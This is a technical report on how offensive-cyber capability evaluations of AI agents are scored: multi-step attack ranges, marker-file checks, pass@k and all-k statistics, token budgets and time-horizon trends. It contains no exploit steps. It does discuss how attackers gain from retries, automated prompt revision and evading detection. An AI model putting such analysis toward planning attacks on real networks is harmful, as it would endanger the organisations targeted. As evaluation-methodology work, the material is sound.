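Outsiders can't fill this gap because Irregular keeps the scenarios private. This protects the test from leaking into training data, but nobody else can check whether the trees include the routes that agents take. Irregular also has a commercial interest in the view that older, public tests are no longer enough, because it tests models for AI developers, as it did with OpenAI in *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The view may well be right, since the saturation of Cybench supports it, but the evidence from CyScenarioBench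 would be stronger if an independent group had examined the scenarios.

### Runs that get stuck early

A range with dependent steps tests later skills only if the agent gets through the earlier ones. AISI encountered this problem with Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that it designed to focus on operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The range has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete it after getting stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

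The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, the first completions by any model. The newer version may also have been better at the industrial part, so this doesn't prove that the earlier version would have completed that part. But the result still shows that the April score would have been a misleading measure of industrial skill.

Even when testers know where a run stopped, they may not know why. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the security skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. A person who knew how to do one difficult step could get a model with the first problem moving again, but a model with the second would probably stall again later.

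Testers could start some runs just beyond the step that stopped an agent. If GLM-5.2 finished from there, that step was probably the main problem. If it soon stalled again, it may have a more general weakness. Additional starting points would also have let AISI test Mythos Preview on the industrial part of Cooling Tower in April. Testers would need to label these results separately, because an agent that starts halfway has an easier task.

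### Checking the machines in AgentCyberRange

The remaining method scores an agent by the state of the machines instead of the route it took. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in China use it in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a benchmark published in June 2026 that anyone can download. One part of the benchmark has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The other has eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, where the agent gets only the addresses of the entry points and has to take over as many machines as possible.

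On the ranges, an agent proves that it controls a host by writing a marker file there. A marker in a folder that ordinary users can write to shows user-level access, and one in a folder reserved for the administrator shows administrator access. A program regularly checks each host for these files. The agent can take any route and gets partial credit for each host it controls along the way.

The method depends on the agent's cooperation, since an agent that takes over a host but doesn't leave the marker gets no credit. Liu and colleagues also told the agents that they would usually score higher by gaining ordinary access to more hosts than by taking full control of one. A real attacker might prefer full control of a single important server, so the score measures how well an agent pursues the goal it was given.

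The web applications need a different check because one application may contain several flaws of the same kind. The agent submits a working demonstration of each flaw it finds. For a flaw that exposes the database, the checking program tests whether the demonstration can read a random string the researchers placed there. It then compares the address the agent attacked with the address of the known flaw, because reading the string shows only that the agent got into the database, not which flaw it found.

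Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model combined with a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent could take at most 150 actions on a web task and 500 on a range, with a limit of two hours for each. The table shows average success rates over three attempts, first with no hints and then with the most detailed ones:

| Model | Web, no hints | Web, most hints | Ranges, no hints | Ranges, most hints |
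|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 33% | 32% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 24% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | 21% | 12% | 16% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3% | 10% | 6% | 13% |

The paper labels these figures "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but they are single-run success rates averaged over three attempts. If a task counts as solved when at least one of three attempts succeeds, GPT-5.5 scores 28% on the web tasks and 44% on the ranges without hints. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on the ranges exclude 12 runs in which it refused to continue, so they measure its performance only when it does not refuse.

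Of the 156 hosts, 43 belong to an attack path and the other 113 are decoys or supporting machines. The range scores are percentages of a total smaller than 156, probably 41 targets, because all the single-attempt and best-of-three scores are multiples of 1/41. GPT-5.5's score of 32% on its first attempt without hints would then mean it reached 13 targets, whereas 32% of all 156 hosts would be about 50.

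Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems are not yet reliable attackers. That is fair for the six systems they tested under a two-hour limit. But they didn't test Mythos Preview, and they acknowledge that longer budgets or better tools might raise the scores.

### How agents failed in AgentCyberRange

The hints help show what held the agents back. On the web tasks, the middle level of hints gives the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the highest level adds the type of each flaw. The addresses raised the best-of-three score by an average of 12 percentage points across the six systems, and the flaw types added only another 3. Many agents could therefore exploit a flaw once they knew where it was but had trouble finding it. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, compared with 11% of those six away.

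On the ranges, the agent gets a map of the network at the middle level and is also told about specific weaknesses at the highest level. On average, the map did not change the best-of-three score, while information about specific weaknesses raised it by 13 points. Knowing which machines exist seems to be of little use to an agent that can't tell which ones are worth attacking.

The run logs fit this explanation. Agents spent much of their effort on hosts with no exploitable weakness, which are common in realistic networks. They were also poor at using one success to prepare the next. In one task, the agent had to take over a company wiki, find credentials there, and use them to read another application's source code, which contained a flaw. Agents got into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. None of the six systems solved the task without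 hints.

Other failures varied from run to run. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a standard tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. A marker file shows whether an attempt succeeded but not why, so researchers have to read the logs to learn whether the agent lacked a skill or made a poor choice.

The check can also miss real successes. During the web tests, agents found vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list. For example, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation and similar work, that might let an attacker take control of the service. The researchers confirmed such finds by hand but kept them out of the main score, which covers only the 110 listed flaws. An agent can therefore get no points for a flaw more serious than any on the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge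 that their checks may also undercount partial progress and alternative routes.

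## How do repeated attempts change the result?

An agent that takes over a network in 30% of its runs will probably succeed at least once in five tries, but probably not twice in a row. Testers use three measures to describe this. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and all-k success is the probability that all k runs succeed. As k grows, pass@k rises and all-k success falls. Some papers write all-k success as pass^k, which is easy to misread as pass@k.

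### Estimating the three measures

If a model's true success rate on a task is p and its runs are independent, the formulas are short:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-k success = p^k

Testers don't know p, though. They only know that the model succeeded c times in n runs. The usual estimators ask what would happen if somebody drew k of those n runs at random. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, C(n−c,k) is the number of ways to choose only failures, and C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose only successes. So:

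estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

estimated all-k success = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, so its pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. Both runs succeeded in 3 of the 45 possible pairs, so all-2 success is 3/45 = 0.07.

Putting 0.30 into the first set of formulas gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, which is noticeably lower than the counting method's result. Those formulas use a 7 in 10 chance of failure for every draw. In the counting method, each failure drawn leaves fewer failures among the remaining runs, so the chance of drawing another falls from 7/10 to 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which makes five failures in a row less likely.

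The direct formula gives results that are too low on average because the 30% it uses is itself an estimate. Suppose the true rate is 30% and many testers each do ten runs. Their direct calculations of pass@5 would average 0.76, while their counting estimates would average 0.83, the correct value. A single tester's counting estimate could still be far off, since it would be 0.78 with two successes and 0.98 with four.

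The counting method needs at least k runs and works better with more. If the number of runs, n, equals k, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1, as in OpenAI's rule of passing a scenario after one success in 16 attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used a finer method in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, calculating pass@12 from 16 runs. With that method, one success in 16 runs gives an estimate of 0.75 instead of 1.

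The number of attempts allowed, k, can affect the result more than the choice of model. Wei and colleagues list values of k from earlier tests of cyber skills: 3 for Cybench, 5 for a benchmark from New York University, 10 for a government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for o3 and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model solves a challenge one time in ten, its pass@3 would be 27% and its pass@30 would be 96%.

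### What ten runs can show

Ten runs leave a lot of doubt about the true success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that doubt for small samples. Its limits come from this formula, where p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A simpler textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable when that rate is very low or very high. For twelve successes in twelve runs, it gives 100% with a margin of error of zero. When every run succeeds or every run fails, testers can instead calculate an exact one-sided limit. After ten failures in ten runs, the upper limit is the success rate at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time.

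| Result | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 30% | about 11–60% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | about 31–83% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | up to 26% |
| 12 in 12 | 100% | 78% or more |

The first two rows match the results of the earlier and newer versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The newer version completed the range twice as often, but the intervals overlap widely. The two versions succeeded in nine of twenty runs combined, six for the newer and three for the earlier. By Fisher's exact test, if both versions were equally good and chance alone decided which runs succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37).

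So these twenty runs are weak evidence either way on whether the newer version is better at this range. With ten runs per version, AISI would often miss a real improvement from 30% to 60%. It would need about fifty runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one at the usual 5% threshold. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had got stuck, are a separate reason to think it had improved.

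Uncertainty about the single-run success rate carries over to pass@k and all-k success. With three successes in ten runs, the Wilson limits for the single-run rate correspond to a pass@5 between 43% and 99%. Reporting the pass@5 estimate of 92% without a range therefore suggests far more precision than ten runs can give.

The last row of the table shows GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. This is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this range, but weaker evidence that it always does. If its true success rate were 78%, five more runs would all succeed only about 29% of the time.

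AISI reports that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in "every completed run". How much this shows depends on why any other runs didn't finish. It is reasonable to leave out a run that stopped because a server crashed, but a run that stopped because the agent used up its budget should count as a failure.

A score of zero in ten runs does not rule out a model that would succeed in a quarter of its runs, and such a model would be useful to an attacker who can make several attempts. To rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row.

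Testing on many challenges gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate, but not of the rate on each challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each of 35 Cybench challenges, for a total of 350 successes. If the runs were independent, its average success rate on those challenges is at least about 99%. But ten successes in ten attempts at a single challenge are consistent with a true rate as low as 74%.

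All these limits describe luck between runs of the same task, not the difference between one network and another.

### Averages over many challenges

On a benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each challenge and then average the results. The average pass@1 is not enough to work out the average pass@k, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread. These invented models have the same pass@1 on a set of ten challenges:

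| Model's results | pass@1 | pass@5 | All-5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves five challenges, never solves the other five | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves each challenge half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Most real results fall between those of the first model, which gains nothing from retrying, and the second, which gains a great deal. On AgentCyberRange's web tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 16% with one attempt and 28% with three. If every vulnerability had been equally hard for it, three attempts would have found about 41%. Some vulnerabilities were evidently much harder for the model than others, and it kept finding the easy ones again on extra attempts.

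Publishing pass@1 together with pass@k would show how much of a model's failure is bad luck and how much is lack of ability. A small gap suggests that more tries won't help much, and that the model will need better skills, tools or information to solve the remaining challenges.

### Which measure suits which question

Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry freely. Someone who has copied a program or an encrypted file can attack it on their own computer a thousand times unnoticed. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is usually easy in cybersecurity, since the attacker either has access or doesn't, and Wei and colleagues consider this one reason repeated attempts are so useful in the field. In a task without such a clear signal, one of the k runs might succeed without anyone being able to tell which.

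News reports often use pass@k without naming it. The Decoder described Mythos Preview as the first model to "clear" both of AISI's ranges, although the newer version failed in 11 of its 20 runs on them. "Clear" is fair if it means the model can do the task, but a reader could easily think it means the model succeeds every time.

All-k success is useful for measuring reliability. A company that wants an agent to test its network every week needs the agent to work every week. The measure drops quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs completes ten in a row only 35% of the time.

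Pass@1 is the natural measure for a criminal who attacks many organisations once each. If pass@1 is 30%, attacking a hundred similar networks once each would compromise about thirty of them, and the criminal wouldn't care much which ones. Neither pass@k nor all-k success gives this expected total.

If a failed attempt can alert a defender, pass@k and all-k success are both the wrong measure. The attacker needs only one success, which makes all-k success too strict, but may not get k attempts, which makes pass@k too generous. A simple model shows how much detection matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure alerts the defender with probability d and ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability:

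p / (p + d − pd)

With a p of 30%, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually if the defender notices no failures (d = 0). The probability of eventual success falls to 68% if the defender notices one failure in five, 46% if the defender notices half, and 30% if the defender notices all of them. In practice, the defender might also notice a successful attack before it does damage, and an attacker might become more careful after a near miss.

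Ranges without active defenders, such as those on which AISI tested Mythos Preview, can't be used to measure d. A pass@5 from such a range describes five attacks, each on a fresh copy of the network whose owner has learned nothing from earlier attacks.

### The cost of another run

More runs would reduce the uncertainty, and they are often practical for capture-the-flag challenges because the equipment is cheap and most runs are short. In RAND's tests of Anthropic models, each challenge took under an hour, and the fees for using the model through the developer's API totaled less than $20 for all the challenges.

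Attempts on cyber ranges cost far more than attempts on capture-the-flag challenges. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. Costs also varied between runs of the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

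At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, which a government institute can afford. The 59 runs needed to rule out a 5% success rate would cost about $25,000 for a model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra, and would take over a hundred days if done one after another. Running them in parallel saves time, but each run needs its own copy of the network, with all its virtual machines, and the testers have to restore each copy before reusing it.

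Comparing more models, ranges or budgets also multiplies the number of runs needed. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on two ranges with varying budgets. Running each model ten times on each range would take 140 long runs for a single budget. Testers with limited access to an unreleased model may have to choose between testing it often on one range and testing it a few times on several.

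### Runs that affect one another

The formulas for pass@k and all-k success, like the intervals above, assume that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run doesn't change the chances of success in the next. A run can break this assumption by changing the target. An agent might create an account, leave a password in a file or crash a service, making the system easier or harder for the next agent to attack.

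RAND observed this in a 2026 study, which followed a randomised trial that AISI had commissioned. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran the trial and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges that made up three complete attacks. Half of them had access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly all participants failed to complete the harder attacks, with or without AI.

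RAND then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding. The models solved every challenge. But in one observed case, a model built on progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money.

RAND treats the case as a warning to defenders that an agent may exploit a system more quickly and cheaply if nobody has fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It is also a warning to testers, because the second model's time and cost are weak evidence of how it would have done from a fresh start. This doesn't undermine RAND's main finding, which requires only one genuine solution to each challenge, but it would make a comparison of the two models' speed unreliable.

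Information can pass between runs even if the machines are reset. For example, a run has an advantage if it receives a list of flags rejected in an earlier run. The later version of Cybench allows three submissions, which belong to one run rather than three independent runs because the agent remembers each rejection and can change its approach.

Several runs can also fail for the same reason, such as overloaded model servers or a faulty tool in the scaffold. Ten failures with a shared cause provide little more information than one. The intervals above would then be too narrow, because their calculation assumes that the runs are independent.

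Attackers have good reason to base each attempt on the results of earlier ones. Someone who has watched an agent fail will usually change the instructions before trying again, and Wei and colleagues automated this process. After each failed run, a model read the log and listed one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The software added this advice to the task description for the next run.

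Each run in such a sequence follows one more round of advice than the run before it, so the runs aren't interchangeable and the counting estimator no longer applies. Wei and colleagues instead recorded whether the agent had succeeded by the kth run. To estimate the probability of success by the kth run well, a tester has to repeat the entire sequence several times, since a single sequence gives only one result for each k.

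### Repeated sampling on a small budget

In 2025, Wei and colleagues tested five ways of improving an agent: repeating runs, allowing more rounds of commands, revising the prompt, training the model on its own successful runs, and having it redesign its scaffold. They wanted to know how much an attacker could gain from a small amount of computing power, without help from an expert or a stronger model.

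The researchers tested repeated runs of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on Cybench, the 200 challenges from New York University and 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, whose puzzles come from a competition for high school students. They ran each challenge 12 times, normally with up to 20 rounds per run, and calculated pass@k for values of k from 1 to 10.

On all three benchmarks, pass@k rose with more attempts, but each extra attempt added less than the one before. For a single challenge, this follows from the formula, since a second success adds nothing. Over a whole benchmark, the gains shrink further because the challenges that remain unsolved are the hard ones. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average often follows a curve of this form:

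pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^(−b))

The curve rises towards 100% only if a is negative and b is positive. The paper says both are typically negative, which is presumably a mistake, because success would then become less likely with every extra attempt.

On the InterCode challenges, the unmodified agent had a pass@1 of 0.58. An attacker with eight hours on an H100 GPU, costing less than $36, could improve this by more than 40%. If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, the score rose above 0.81. Revising the prompt after each failure gave the largest gain, ahead of simply repeating the attempt.

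The baseline allowed one attempt per challenge, while the best method allowed up to 15, so much of the 40% improvement comes from the extra attempts rather than from greater skill. An attacker who can retry would still benefit from it.

Wei and colleagues reported separate results for "stateful" targets, which keep a record of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. On these targets they allowed only one attempt (k = 1) and no prompt revision. They argue that risk assessments should treat stateful and stateless targets separately, which would be a sensible rule for ranges too.

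Training can raise an agent's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of 54 challenges. After five passes through the data, it did better than the original model on the test challenges at every k. After ten passes, it had a higher pass@1 on the challenges used for training, but a lower pass@k at large values of k. Its attempts had become too similar, so a retry was more likely to repeat the same mistake.

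The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model was far weaker than current ones and the InterCode challenges were easy. Wei and colleagues calculated the margins of error by resampling the 12 results for each challenge. They didn't also resample the challenges, as AISI does, so the margins don't apply to new challenges. The method also treats a challenge with 12 failures as if its success rate were known to be zero, because every resample contains 12 failures, but the true rate could be as high as 22%.

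### How optstop decides when to stop

Testers usually run every task the same number of times, fixed in advance, which wastes runs on tasks where the answer is already clear. Stopping early saves money but can distort the result. If a tester stops at the first success and estimates the success rate as one divided by the number of runs, the estimates for a model with a true rate of 30% will average 52%.

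AISI's free tool optstop stops testing once the estimated success rate is precise enough, rather than when a particular outcome occurs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After new results, the software calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default), given the data and some starting assumptions. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a limit set by the tester. A limit of 0.05 gives the estimate a precision of about 2.5 percentage points either way.

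The software can use this rule to stop repeating a single task or to stop testing a whole group, such as one model on one set of tasks. For a group, it uses a hierarchical statistical model, which draws on the results from all the tasks to estimate each one while still allowing some to be harder. This helps when some tasks have had many more runs than others.

The other stopping rule applies when extra runs barely narrow the interval. A group that meets neither rule completes all its planned runs. Readers need to know which rule ended the runs, because an interval that has stopped shrinking may still be wide. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the software records the reason for each stop, so testers can publish it with the score.

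If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so stopping the test requires much more evidence. Otherwise, a run of early failures could end the test before a rare but important success.

The method also depends on the order of the tasks. If the easy ones come first, the early scores will be too high and the software may stop before it reaches the hard ones. Pilditch therefore requires that the order be random and that runs within a group be interchangeable. Runs would not be interchangeable if the prompt were revised after each failure.

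Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and level of performance, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Every test ran to the end, and the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail scores, the reduction was 59% to 84%. It was smallest for models that passed about half the time, because results near 50% vary the most.

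None of the tests involved cybersecurity. The pass-or-fail tests used questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and no model scored low enough to trigger the protection for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately. The savings should carry over best to large sets of capture-the-flag challenges, which also have many tasks and quick pass-or-fail results.

With these settings, the precision rule would rarely apply on a range. Estimating a success rate of about 30% to within 2.5 percentage points takes roughly 1,600 runs, or about $270,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy. A tester could accept a much wider interval, and AISI notes that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot, but there is little to cut when only ten runs are planned. AISI suggests that testers first try the software on finished results, then have it report possible savings during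 a full test, and only then allow it to stop runs.

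## How does the token budget change the result?

The same model can fail a task with 2.5 million tokens and solve it with 50 million. Until late 2025, testers could mostly ignore the token budget, because models got stuck early and extra tokens made a test more expensive without raising the score. Newer models keep making progress for much longer, so their scores depend heavily on how many tokens the tester allows.

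### Why a run needs a cap

A stuck agent may keep trying variations of a failed command for as long as it is allowed to run, so testers limit the tokens, turns (rounds of issuing a command and reading the output), time or money it can use.

An agent uses up its token budget sooner than the length of its record suggests, because the model usually rereads the whole record on every turn and most budgets count all of that reading. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second, and so on, for a total of 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 after n turns. After 100 turns, the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 5 million. A budget of 2.5 million would end this run after about 70 turns.

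Compaction keeps a long record within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When the record reaches a set length, the model writes a summary of the earlier turns, the scaffold replaces those turns with the summary, and the run continues. In its main experiments, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* set this length at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models it tested. *Beyond Success Rate* used compaction when the record filled 90% of the window.

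Compaction also makes long runs cheaper, because the model never rereads much more than the threshold on any turn. But a summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as a password or the fact that it has already tried a route and failed. A model may therefore do badly late in a run because its summary is missing information.

### One long run or several short ones

A tester with 100 million tokens can use them all on one run or divide them among several. A long run gives the agent time to explore and correct mistakes. Several shorter runs let it start over, which helps if an early mistake would otherwise spoil the rest of the run.

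*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with several short runs on five benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. With a total of 10 million tokens per task, models solved an average of 65.7% of the tasks in a single run, and 72.0% at least once in ten runs of 1 million tokens each. The short runs only did as well as the long run once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs even at 10 million. Newer models generally gained less from fresh starts than older ones.

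On a cyber range, how the token budget is divided among runs can decide whether any run succeeds. AISI's mid-2026 analysis, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens therefore allows three runs long enough to possibly succeed. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would use the same total but, on this evidence, would all fail.

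### What AISI and Irregular found

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported a joint experiment on larger budgets. Each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used compaction or something similar.

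Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but newer models gained more. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in the field. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks within 50 million tokens but not within 10 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. Going from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens per run, but getting the same gain from a budget of 50 million takes another 50 million.

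The mix of tasks probably explains part of this pattern. AISI suggests that each increase in the budget makes another group of tasks solvable. If the tasks' token requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average score will rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, even if each task goes abruptly from impossible to easy. A test with a different mix of tasks would produce a curve of a different shape.

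The runs were fairly cheap. At AISI, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At Irregular, averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

AISI lists several limits to the findings. The experiment covered only cyber tasks. It couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, although differences between models on the same type of scaffold suggest that the model matters. It also included too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves might shift with more data.

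The later paper supports the main result with ten models and 71 capture-the-flag challenges. It counts a model's score as having levelled off if, between half the budget and the full budget, the score rises at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

On The Last Ones, two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens, probably for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped making progress at a low score, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI said in May that performance on the range would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Each model had so few runs that neither the levelling off nor the predicted improvement is certain.

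### From human times to a time horizon

Fitting a time horizon, AISI's measure of how long a task a model can complete, starts with a human expert's time for each task. Testers then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. A common choice is the logistic curve, where t is the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

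The fit gives values for a, which reflects the model's overall ability, and b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the fitted success rate is 50%, so log₂ t = a/b. For the 80% horizon that AISI now uses, log₂ t = (a − ln 4)/b, because 80% success means odds of four to one. If a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes and b is 0.69, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Two reports can therefore give very different horizons for the same model if they use different success rates.

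Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an earlier attempt to fit such curves, combined five datasets for this reason. Their tasks ranged from terminal commands that take a person less than a minute to challenges that take many hours.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. This means that the model would succeed 80% of the time, under those conditions, on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

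To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

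### How the horizon depends on the budget

In mid-2026, AISI compared horizons at different token budgets using the same runs, since a run that succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a success at any larger budget and a failure at any smaller one. For the best models of the time, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

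A separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. In all three cases, each doubling of the budget made the horizon about 50 to 70% longer, which is fairly close agreement for studies with different tasks and success rates.

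The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others. The longest task in May 2026 was 12 hours, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI now calculates horizons at high budgets with a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of the curve's parameters and so gives an estimate even when a model rarely fails. That estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The data support a large increase in the horizon much better than they support the exact number of hours.

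The token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

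Even the slower of these rates is much faster than the February estimate of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, although both used a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The difference must come mainly from the choice of models and dates, since the newer trend covers only the past year and includes the models that exceeded the earlier trend. The choice of period therefore affected the doubling time about as much as the twentyfold increase in budget did, so a doubling time is hard to interpret unless its source states both the period and the token budget.

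AISI attributes the steeper trend to newer models making better use of extra tokens. But MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the maximum useful budget had grown over time, while the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Both findings can be right, because the effect varies between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models gained much more from each tenfold increase in tokens on capture-the-flag challenges, but hardly more on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

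### Why a fixed cap hits ranges harder

Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens. For 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. It describes the relationship as a power law, with tokens proportional to human time raised to an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

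These statements don't fit together well. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but an increase from thousands to millions is usually much larger than that. AISI had not yet published the full analysis, and the exponent may instead describe how human time rises with tokens. Either way, longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts those tasks off first.

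A token cap limits an agent more on a range than on a set of separate challenges, because the steps of a range share one budget. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per run, an agent attempting 32 separate challenges has 80 million tokens in total, and failing one challenge doesn't affect the others. Under the same cap, an agent attempting the 32 steps of The Last Ones has about 78,000 tokens per step. If it spends half the budget on an early step, it has less left for every later one.

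An expert takes about 20 hours to complete the range, and a model needs 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million per expert hour. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cover less than two hours of the expert's work. With a low token cap, a range mostly tests the early steps, and no model can complete it, however good it is.

### Cost per success

A higher success rate may not be worth the extra cost, so Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $60 each and three succeed, the cost per success is $600 / 3 = $200. The failed runs are included because an attacker would have to pay for them too.

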